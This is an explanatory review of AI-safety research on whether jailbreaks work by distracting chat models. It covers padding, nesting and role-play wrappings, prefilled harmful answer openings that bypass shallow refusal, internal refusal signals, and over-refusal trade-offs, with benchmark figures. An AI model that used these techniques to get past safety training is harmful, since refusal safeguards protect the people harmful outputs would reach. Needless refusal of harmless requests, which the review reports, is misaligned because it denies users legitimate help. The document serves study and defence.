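# Are Jailbreaks Partly a Failure to Ignore Irrelevant Context?

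## What distraction and jailbreaks are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could do harm. Chat models have two failures that look rather alike from the outside. Irrelevant text in a prompt can lead a model to get a question wrong that it otherwise gets right, and text around a harmful request can lead a model to fulfil a request that it refuses when asked plainly.

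An irrelevant sentence can make a language model fail a school arithmetic problem that it otherwise solves. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts her two months, so she spends $48 a year. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, gave this problem to a model, which solved it. They then added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one of the prompting methods they tried, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every ten months and gave an answer of $960.

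Rewriting a harmful request can make a model stop refusing it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, both in plain wording and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The rewriting did not change what the requests asked for, but the share of unsafe answers to those about violent crime rose from 1.56 percent to 16.67 percent.

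A distractor is text in a prompt that should not change the correct answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. The wrapping is everything in that prompt except the harmful request. If wrapping works by distracting the model, whatever helps a model ignore distractors should also make it harder to jailbreak.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

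After its initial training on large quantities of text, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers add this behavior through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. If some examples pair a harmful prompt with a polite refusal, the model also learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a training mix with about 5 percent refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95 percent of harmful prompts.

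Large developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. What the model learns depends heavily on how those answers are scored. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's older practice as teaching the model to choose between full compliance and outright refusal. They call the result brittle because the choice depends on how malicious the prompt appears. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more malicious. Neither prompt contained anything irrelevant, so refusal can fail without a distractor.

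For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the score to *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the answer's helpfulness and *s* its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation sets *s*, and therefore the reward, to zero, however helpful the answer is. A bare refusal gets a low reward because *h* is low. OpenAI thus judges the answer instead of the prompt, and wrapping disguises a prompt more easily than it disguises an answer. This is a reason to expect the newer method to resist jailbreaks better, but Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, not on a set of jailbreaks.

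### What a prompt contains and what attention does with it

The user's question is often a small part of what a model receives. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved documents, search results, fragments of conversation and sub-agent traces as other inputs. Companies that build applications also add standing instructions.

Developers rank these sources in what is called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) assigns every instruction an authority level, so that a user can change the tone of an answer but cannot lift a hard safety rule. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe a related scheme of trust among Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. A model follows the hierarchy only as far as training has taught it to, because it receives everything as one long sequence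 of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins.

Attention is the operation by which one position in that sequence draws on others. At each position, an attention head (a mid-sized model has about a thousand) gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and adds up information from all of them in proportion:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here *v* is the information the head takes from a position, and α is the weight it puts on that position. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others.

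A passage's attention share is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 20-token request would get a share of 20 percent in a 100-token prompt but only 2 percent in a 1,000-token prompt. This drop in share is called dilution. Real heads do not spread their weight evenly, and a head can put nearly all of it on a few tokens even in a very long prompt, so researchers have to measure dilution in each case rather than infer it from prompt length alone.

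Even a few irrelevant words can lower a model's score for the correct answer. Kukreja and colleagues had models complete a sentence about the capital of Germany and recorded the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which a model computes a word's probability. Adding "Computers are useful" before the sentence lowered the logit by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" about tenfold if the scores of all other words stay the same. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2. In this example at least, the size of the drop depended on what the added text contained.

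### The arithmetic tests of 2023

Older question-answering systems had already proved vulnerable to distracting sentences, but work on the distractibility of large language models goes back largely to GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), a test set built by Shi and colleagues. They took 100 problems that at least one prompting method could solve and generated 58,052 variants, each with one extra sentence. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the correct answers. They then ran 4,000 of the variants on two OpenAI models of the time. The figures below are for one of these, code-davinci-002. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the figures don't indicate how accurate current models are.

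| Prompting method | Clean accuracy (%) | With a distractor (%) | Drop (points) | Problems solved in every variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example with steps | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 6 |
| Splitting into sub-problems | 94.0 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 18 |
| Writing a short program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 5 |
| "Think step by step", no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 1 |
| Worked example, vote over 20 answers | 96.0 | 88.1 | 7.9 | 30 |
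| Sub-problems, vote over 20 answers | 99.0 | 93.4 | 5.6 | 45 |

Added sentences lowered accuracy more when they stayed on the problem's topic. With a worked example in the prompt, accuracy was 63.1 percent with on-topic sentences and 80.7 percent with off-topic ones. Sentences that reused names from the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences with new names. The size of the number in the added sentence made less difference.

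Several remedies improved accuracy. An instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it from 72.4 to 77.8 percent, and a worked example containing a distractor raised it to 76.8 percent. Neither noticeably reduced accuracy on problems without distractors. Voting among 20 sampled answers helped most. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7 percent of the problems, which suggests that the distractor made the model less likely to produce the right answer but still able to.

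Later distractor tests cover reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, and the conditions in which agents operate. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put long stretches of Shakespeare in front of a problem, because long-running agents inevitably accumulate material irrelevant to their current task, and reports that such context shortens the models' reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also tests reasoning models against distractors. Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from distractors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images generally mention distractors more often than their base models do, and that these mentions are more common in wrong answers.

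However, plain irrelevant text now distracts models much less than it used to. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on a four-step deduction hidden among up to 128 unrelated rules. Nine never fell below 95 percent accuracy. The worst result came from a reasoning model, deepseek-r1:14b, which dropped to 65 percent at 64 rules. These distractors shared no terms with the deduction, so they are closer to GSM-IC's off-topic sentences, which are less distracting, than to its on-topic ones.

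### Three kinds of wrapping

Padding wraps the harmful request in irrelevant text. Nesting places the request inside another task. Role-play framing asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction. A single prompt can combine these techniques.

Role-play is the most familiar jailbreak technique. In the red-teaming challenge (an organised attempt to make models misbehave) behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 adversarial dialogues, 51 percent of the total. Role-play is also among the more effective techniques. Maple and colleagues got unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time with role-play and template techniques, and 32.8 percent of the time with techniques that enclose the request in a structured format, their scheme's closest category to nesting. Techniques that encode or perturb the wording, or order the model to drop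 its rules, worked 12 to 15 percent of the time.

Only padding is plainly a distractor in the sense of GSM-IC. An outer task or a fictional frame, such as a request for a villain's speech, is an instruction that a model should ordinarily follow. A model that ignored every such frame would be useless for fiction. Developers want the model to follow the frame and still refuse the harmful request inside it, which is harder than ignoring the frame.

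### How researchers measure both failures

Distractibility is accuracy on clean prompts minus accuracy on prompts with distractors. For the worked-example method in the table, that is 95.0 − 72.4, or 22.6 points. This difference should be read alongside the clean accuracy. "Think step by step" drops only 15 points, but it starts from a much lower accuracy, so the drop is about a third of its correct answers, compared with about a quarter for the worked-example method.

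Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils when a given jailbreak technique is applied. Maple and colleagues subtract the rate for the same requests asked plainly and call the difference the resilience gap, which is a jailbreak counterpart of distractibility. Across all their models and techniques, the rate rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered prompts than to the plain ones. These models may have recognised the technique and refused, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or there may have been errors in the judging. The results don't show which explanation is right.

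Refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines, is easier to compute, since a search for stock phrases will do. It is a poor stand-in for harm. Suppose a model receives the same 100 harmful requests in three forms (the numbers are invented):

| Form of the request | Refused | Usable harmful help | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| With padding | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| With role-play framing | 80 | 18 | 2 |

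Padding removes 35 refusals and role-play only 15, so padding looks more dangerous when judged by refusals, but it produces only 5 harmful answers compared with 18 for role-play. The other 35 answers under padding might be muddled or off the subject, as one should expect if padding distracts the model, because distraction would make it worse at giving a harmful answer as well as at refusing.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts answers like these, which miss the malicious intent but give an attacker nothing useful, in a separate class. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published attack success rates, and one reason they give is that some studies count anything short of an explicit refusal as a success. A study could also make the opposite error and count an answer as safe because it condemns an act, even though it then explains how to do it. They therefore give each answer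 separate scores for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. A top score on either usually makes the answer unsafe, so their "unsafe" is somewhat wider than "fulfilled".

Automated judges also make errors. The judging system that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4 percent of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9 percent of those labeled safe. The second rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the system labeled only 18.65 percent of all answers to altered prompts unsafe. The answers with human labels were presumably harder to judge. Rates measured by automated judges are more reliable for comparing conditions than as absolute figures.

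A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything, and Askell and Carlsmith explicitly reject a "refuse-if-in-doubt" kind of help. Measuring over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, catches this problem. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models to refuse in three ways and measured both rates. On Gemma-2-9B, training on pairs of better and worse answers cut attack success to 3.4 percent on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, but the model then refused 31.6 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Training on written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful reduced over-refusal to 0.8 percent but left attack success at 38.6 percent. Plain supervised fine-tuning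 did badly on both measures, with 44.2 percent attack success and 36 percent over-refusal.

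## What the distraction explanation claims and what would count against it

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) state the distraction explanation most directly, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They group jailbreaks with sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user states. They argue that in both cases the model answers well when asked plainly but badly when the prompt also contains irrelevant cues. One of their examples is a model that refuses to help build a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one.

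This description also covers the neighbour in the soap problem. But two failures can fit the same description and have different causes, so it helps to split the explanation into separately testable claims.

### Correlation, mechanism and transfer

The correlation claim is that more distractible models are easier to jailbreak. Researchers can check it by measuring distractibility and jailbreak success across many models. A correlation would not establish a common cause, though, because developers of stronger, less distractible models may also do more safety training.

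The direction of the correlation could also depend on the wrapping. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested a popular role-play prompt that worked on 97 percent of harmful requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75 percent with the stronger GPT-4. When they encoded the requests instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoded text, gave harmful answers 3 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4. Even a single model has no fixed level of vulnerability. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the same assigned persona can raise attack success in one pairing of model and technique and lower it in another.

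The mechanism claim is that one internal process causes both failures. Dilution is the obvious candidate, since added text could draw attention away from the numbers in an arithmetic problem and from the harmful words in a request. A change inside the model that fixed one failure without affecting the other would count against the claim. The claim could still be true if the two failures showed no correlation across models, because differences in safety training between developers might hide the effect of distractibility.

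The transfer claim is that training a model to ignore harmless distractors also makes it comply less with wrapped harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues reduced attack success by training models to answer wrapped prompts as they answer plain ones, but those wrapped prompts were jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks should help a model resist them under almost any explanation, so a test of transfer has to keep harmful requests out of the training data.

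### When wrapping counts as irrelevant

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define invariance with a formula that also works as a definition of irrelevance. Let *x* be a prompt, *g* a change to the prompt, and *f*(*x*) the right response to *x*. The change is irrelevant if

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for all *x*.

In the soap problem, *g* adds the sentence about the neighbour, and the right answer is $48 with or without it. A model is distracted if it gives the right response to *x* but not to *g*(*x*). Two responses can count as the same even if they are worded differently, as with two refusals.

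The formula must hold for all *x*, including harmless requests. If *x* is a seriously harmful request, the right response is a refusal whatever the wrapping. If we considered only such requests, every jailbreak would look like a case of distraction, and the explanation would be true by definition and useless. Avoiding this requires applying the same wrapping to harmless requests and checking whether the right response stays the same.

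Padding passes. A question about photosynthesis deserves the same answer after three pages of unrelated text, and a harmful request deserves the same refusal.

The outer task in a nested prompt is only partly irrelevant. If the task is to translate a passage and answer a question in it, the right response includes a translation, which the question alone would not call for. But the decision about the harmful part should stay the same. Wei and colleagues similarly counted an answer as a refusal if it dealt with the harmless requests in a prompt and declined the harmful one.

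Role-play fits the distraction explanation worst, because a model asked to explain photosynthesis as a pirate should change nearly every sentence. Pres and colleagues have a second formula for such cases, *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)), which they call equivariance. Here *g*′ is the change that the response should undergo. For the pirate, *g*′ puts the explanation into a pirate's voice. For a harmful request, *g*′ should turn a refusal into another refusal, perhaps in character. After Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of its refusals were direct, while in others it played the role but gave no useful help.

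A professional setting can even change whether the model should answer at all. If a hospital's system prompt states that the users are nurses, a question about overdoses may deserve more detail than it would from an anonymous teenager. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play wrappings, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. These are all real kinds of work, so the settings are not simply irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training might teach models to ignore too much, and Pres and colleagues say it is an open question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

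### The selectivity problem

Jailbreaks differ from most ways of making a model fail because the attacker needs the model to do something well. Wei and colleagues contrast jailbreaks, which are meant to bring out an unsafe capability, with the adversarial inputs studied in older work, which are meant to cause errors. Distraction also causes errors, so anyone who claims that wrapping distracts a model enough to make it overlook the harm in a request must also explain why the model still follows the rest of the request.

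There are four possible outcomes:

| | Task carried out | Task dropped or botched |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm noticed** | Harmful answer, because the model discounts the harm | Refusal |
| **Harm missed** | Harmful answer, because nothing triggers a refusal | Muddled or off-topic answer |

A jailbreak has to land in the left column. Plain distraction should push answers down and to the right, towards the muddled ones.

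This is a smaller problem for the distraction explanation than it first appears. Suppose a model refuses a share *p* of harmful requests and competently answers a share *c* of the rest. The attack success rate is then (1 − *p*) × *c*. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Refused (*p*) | Competent when not refusing (*c*) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 95% | 80% | 4% |
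| Distraction that damages both | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Wrapping that damages only refusal | 60% | 80% | 32% |
| Heavy distraction that damages both | 20% | 10% | 8% |

Distraction that halves the model's competence can still quadruple attack success, because the model refuses nearly every harmful request without padding, so attack success starts low and has a lot of room to rise. A rise in attack success under padding therefore doesn't show that distraction damages refusal selectively. Researchers also need to know the model's competence under padding, *c*, which they can estimate by adding the same padding to harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If distraction is the cause, performance on those tasks should fall too, and attack success should eventually decline as the padding gets heavier. Here too, researchers must not count muddled answers as harmful, a mistake that *An Empirical Measurement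 of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also warns against.

Wei and colleagues made a small check of this kind. They placed 32 harmful requests among unrelated harmless ones. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 44 percent of the harmful requests, and Claude v1.3 to 47 percent. Only 6 percent of GPT-4's answers, and none of Claude's, were unclear or off topic. Both models also correctly answered a harmless question presented the same way. This looks like selective damage, but the researchers tested only one harmless question, which was easy, and did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy.

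### Whether the model notices the harm

Researchers can get some idea of which row of the two-by-two table a jailbreak falls in by measuring the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token. They average these states over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones, which gives a direction. They can then measure how far a new prompt's state lies along that direction. "Noticing" harm here means only that the state lies far along such a direction.

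*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes two such directions, one for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and one for refusal at the very end of the prompt. It distinguishes them by asking the model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

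Chowdhury and colleagues followed the signal through role-play prompts. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and computed

ρ = (**δ** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**),

where **r** is the average difference between the harmful and harmless states without wrapping, and **δ** is the same difference with it. A value near 1 means that the signal has kept its strength, and a value near 0 means that it is almost gone. In three open-weight models, where role-play had removed a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. Where the model still refused despite the role-play, ρ at that point was 0.26 to 0.30.

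The harm was therefore still detectable inside the model at the request, which rules out the simplest distraction explanation for these prompts, that the model never represents the harm. The wrapping might still stop information about harm from reaching the start of the answer, but this explanation must also account for why information about the task still reaches it. The evidence for selective loss is also weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the cases Chowdhury and colleagues count as removed refusals include some answers that neither refused nor helped.

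Other wrappings work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Persona framing kept the harmfulness signal and suppressed refusal. Rewriting the request suppressed the harmfulness signal instead, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Persona framing therefore belongs in the top row of the table and the other two in the bottom row, so jailbreaks are unlikely to all have a single cause.

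Chua and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, though more weakly for requests disguised as code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that recognition of harm grows as a harmful answer gets longer, but that it shows clearly only when researchers insert the special markers that normally open a model's turn. The model keeps writing after it recognises the harm, which we would not expect if distraction were the only cause. This suggests a separate weakness in how models learn to refuse.

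### Three rival explanations

Wei and colleagues propose two explanations that don't involve distraction. One, which they call "competing objectives", is that developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Role-play does this by giving the model detailed instructions that it would violate by refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the content of the wrapping while keeping its form. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25 percent of the 32 requests when the rules discouraged refusals, 3 percent when they asked plainly, and none when the rules were reversed to encourage caution. If only the presence of extra text mattered, the two sets of rules should have worked about equally well. The sample is small (25 percent is eight requests). The arithmetic tests also showed that distractors vary in strength with their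 content, so the result counts against simple dilution more than against distraction in general.

Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a wide range of text and learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so some prompts fall within its abilities but outside its safety training. The encoded requests are the clearest case, because GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding but its safety training probably contained few encoded requests to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

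Wei and colleagues put their unrelated-requests wrapping under this heading, even though they call it "distractors". On their account, the wrapping works because the prompt has an unfamiliar form, which doesn't require any fault in the model's attention. This rival explanation is the hardest to separate from distraction, because long irrelevant text is often both distracting and unlike anything in the safety training. One hint comes from Claude v1.3, which gave no harmful answers to any of the role-play prompts, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, but remained vulnerable to the unrelated-requests wrapping. Its resistance was crude, since it also refused a harmless question in the role-play wrapping, but it shows that a developer can block one kind of wrapping while the model remains vulnerable to another.

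Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a third explanation, which is that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token of *h* | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, first token of *h*).

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then looks safe, but if anything gets it past the first token, it will probably continue.

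Two of their experiments support this. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests. When Qi and colleagues began its answers with an apologetic refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The safety-trained version gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57 percent of the time when they supplied the first 40.

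Ordinary training leaves this gap because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't close it either, because a model that already opens with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, half of the time making the refusal start partway through a harmful answer. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. On one test set, the success rate of attacks that append a string found by automated search fell from 65.6 to 19 percent. This training did not teach the model to ignore distractors, so at least some resistance to jailbreaks has another source. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026)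 shows that training in a staged order can also make a model keep suppressing unsafe text deep into an answer. But Qi and colleagues did not test padding or role-play, so we can only infer how far their explanation extends to those.

### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Padding | Role-play | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Raises attack success and harms performance on harmless tasks | Works about as well as equally distracting text with no role | Practice on harmless distractors lowers attack success |
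| Competing objectives | Does little, since it asks for nothing | Works better the more its instructions conflict with refusing | Practice in putting safety above other instructions helps |
| Mismatched generalisation | Works if the prompt is unlike the safety training, even when harmless tasks go well | Works until safety training covers it | Examples of refusal help with the kinds of wrapping they include |
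| Refusal in the first few words | Works only if it changes how the answer opens | Works when the character would not open with a refusal | Refusals that begin mid-answer help |

The explanations are compatible, and some combinations would solve the selectivity problem. If refusal depends on the first few words of the response, a brief distraction at the start could prevent it. The model could still complete the task because it can return to the request at every later word. If refusal was learned from relatively few training examples, a mild distraction might disrupt it but leave intact the abilities trained on more examples. In both cases, distraction would trigger the failure, and the way the model learned to refuse would explain why other abilities survive.

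Role-play is the hardest test of the distraction explanation. Researchers can compare a role-play prompt with neutral text of the same length that lowers accuracy on harmless tasks by the same amount. If the role-play prompt produces many more harmful answers, something other than distraction must explain the difference.

Training a model on harmless distractors is the clearest test of the distraction explanation, provided the distractors are plain statements. If they include instructions, the model also practises deciding which instructions to follow, and the competing-objectives explanation would predict better resistance to jailbreaks as well. Researchers would have to check that the model had not just learned to refuse long or cluttered prompts.

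## Experiments that put irrelevant text around harmful requests

Padding prompts with irrelevant text is the most direct behavioural test of the distraction explanation, which predicts that padding will raise attack success and lower performance on harmless tasks. In models from 2025, researchers mostly found that padding lowered performance without much increasing harmful help. Refusal rates also changed, but in one model they went up.

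### Up to 200,000 tokens around an agent's task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used padding of up to 200,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. Their models acted as agents, working through each task in several steps with access to tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a test set with simulated tools and 44 tasks in eight categories of harm, including fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to call and spells out the steps, so that a failure would reflect the padding more than the task's difficulty. They also padded harmless tasks.

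For each attempt they recorded whether the model refused, and they scored how much of the task it completed on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried four types of padding:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the task's category of harm
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Random tokens and fiction are clearly irrelevant, but the related passages are less clearly so. The descriptions of other tasks are themselves instructions, which the model has to distinguish from its own task. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

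| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell to about a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% | Dropped sharply after 50,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Rose up to 50,000 tokens, then fell back to its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
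| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Low from the start, fell slightly | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok 4 Fast is wide because Hadeliya and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how far its refusal rate fell at 200,000 tokens. Their abstract gives a rate of about 10 percent, but in the results they write that the rate halved, which would leave about 40 percent. The discrepancy matters less because Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks at that length, so it would be of little use to an attacker even if it rarely refused.

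GPT-4.1-nano refused more and also became less able. The formula from the previous section, attack success = (1 − *p*) × *c*, gives a rough check on whether those two changes explain its lower score on harmful tasks. If we take the score on harmless tasks as its competence *c*, then

without padding: (1 − 0.05) × 0.80 = 0.76

with 200,000 tokens: (1 − 0.40) × 0.40 = 0.24

The predicted score falls to about a third, which matches what Hadeliya and colleagues observed. The match is only approximate because the score on harmless tasks already counts any refusals of those tasks as failures. Padding clearly distracted this model, but it did not specifically weaken refusal.

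It is odd that padding can make a model refuse more. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A model may refuse because it can't interpret its prompt. The researchers also used the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its ability kept falling. Its refusals therefore had no simple relationship to either the length of the padding or the loss of ability.

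DeepSeek-V3.1's results come closest to what the distraction explanation predicts. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed slightly more of the harmful tasks. The effect disappeared with longer padding.

The type of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks, which was highest with fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Related passages lowered the score more than unrelated fiction did, much as on-topic sentences did in the arithmetic tests. Grok 4 Fast showed no such pattern.

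Both models lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The amount of added text cannot fully explain this, because if attention were spread evenly, the task would get the same share in either position. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models struggle when a lot of text comes between the instruction and the point where they start to act on it.

Some refusals came late, after the agent had called at least one tool. These were a small part of the total, but their share grew with padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. A late refusal counts the same as an immediate one in the refusal rate, even though the agent may already have done part of the harm.

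### A plainly stated request inside a book

A second test covers more models and simpler tasks. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 100 harmful requests. In a control condition, they inserted each request word for word at a random point in unrelated book text, then asked a neutral question about the inserted material. Without book text, almost no answers fulfilled the harmful request. On average, 96 percent of answers were still safe with 16,000 tokens of book text, and 95 percent with 64,000 tokens.

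Most of the decline comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100 to 72 percent and then to 55 percent. At 64,000 tokens, the other fourteen models averaged about 97 percent, and six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 100. The lowest of the fourteen were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 91 percent. Unrelated text can therefore remove much of a fairly recent model's protection, but this is unusual.

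Fu and colleagues defined "safe" broadly in these figures. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only a 5, which meant the answer completely fulfilled the harmful request, as unsafe. An answer with some prohibited content could therefore count as safe, as could one from a model that failed to find the request in the book.

Fu and colleagues checked how often models overlook the request by repeating the test with harmless requests. GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, handled 95 percent of these correctly without book text and 75 percent with 64,000 tokens of it. Its safety on harmful requests fell from 100 to 99 percent. Even if it overlooked a quarter of the harmful requests, it fulfilled only about 1 in 75 of the rest. Putting the same padding around harmful and harmless requests is the right way to test the distraction explanation, and in this model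 the padding reduced ability far more than it reduced refusal. The result was a little weaker on another set of harmful requests, where the model's safety fell from 98 to 92 percent.

The test differs from ordinary padding in that the harmful request is part of a document and the user's own question is neutral. A model might therefore treat the request as quoted material, and it may be more or less cautious about such material than about a request the user makes directly.

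In the main experiment in the same work, the text never states the harmful aim. Models could often infer the aim and still not refuse. This weakness was much larger than the one in the control condition, but it arises from text that is relevant to the request.

### Documents chosen because they are relevant

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, found far larger drops in safety. Their test has 1,543 cases, each with an instruction and a context averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers found web documents on a risky topic, then used them to write instructions that were likely to draw an unsafe answer. All sixteen models were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone.

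These documents are part of the task, not distractors. An instruction to summarise or rewrite a text makes little sense without the text, and a document about a crime may contain the material that would make the answer harmful. The right response can also depend on the document. A drop in safety here is evidence that models handle sensitive documents badly, which is a different problem from failing to ignore irrelevant text.

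The scoring also exaggerates the drop. Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, with the document before the instruction and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. With the instruction alone, a model needed just one safe answer. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model that is safe 74.2 percent of the time would pass 0.742 × 0.742, or 55.1 percent, of the cases. The table compares the results with this figure for eight of the models.

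| Model | Safe, instruction alone (%) | Safe, with document (%) | Expected from scoring alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

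In practice, a model's two answers to the same instruction will tend to agree, so the scoring rule probably explains less than the last column suggests. It could still account for much of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not for the drops of about 60 points in the two smallest models. The Claude models held up best, followed by Gemini and GPT-4o, then the open-weight models. All of these models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

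Two smaller experiments come closer to testing distraction. In one, for 400 of the instructions, Lu and colleagues replaced the relevant document with equally long text, either random words or a document about a different safety issue. The GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models they tested were all least safe with the relevant document. But the type of text made fairly little difference in the Llama models, which suggests that almost any long text weakened their safety. Relevance mattered more in the GPT-4o models.

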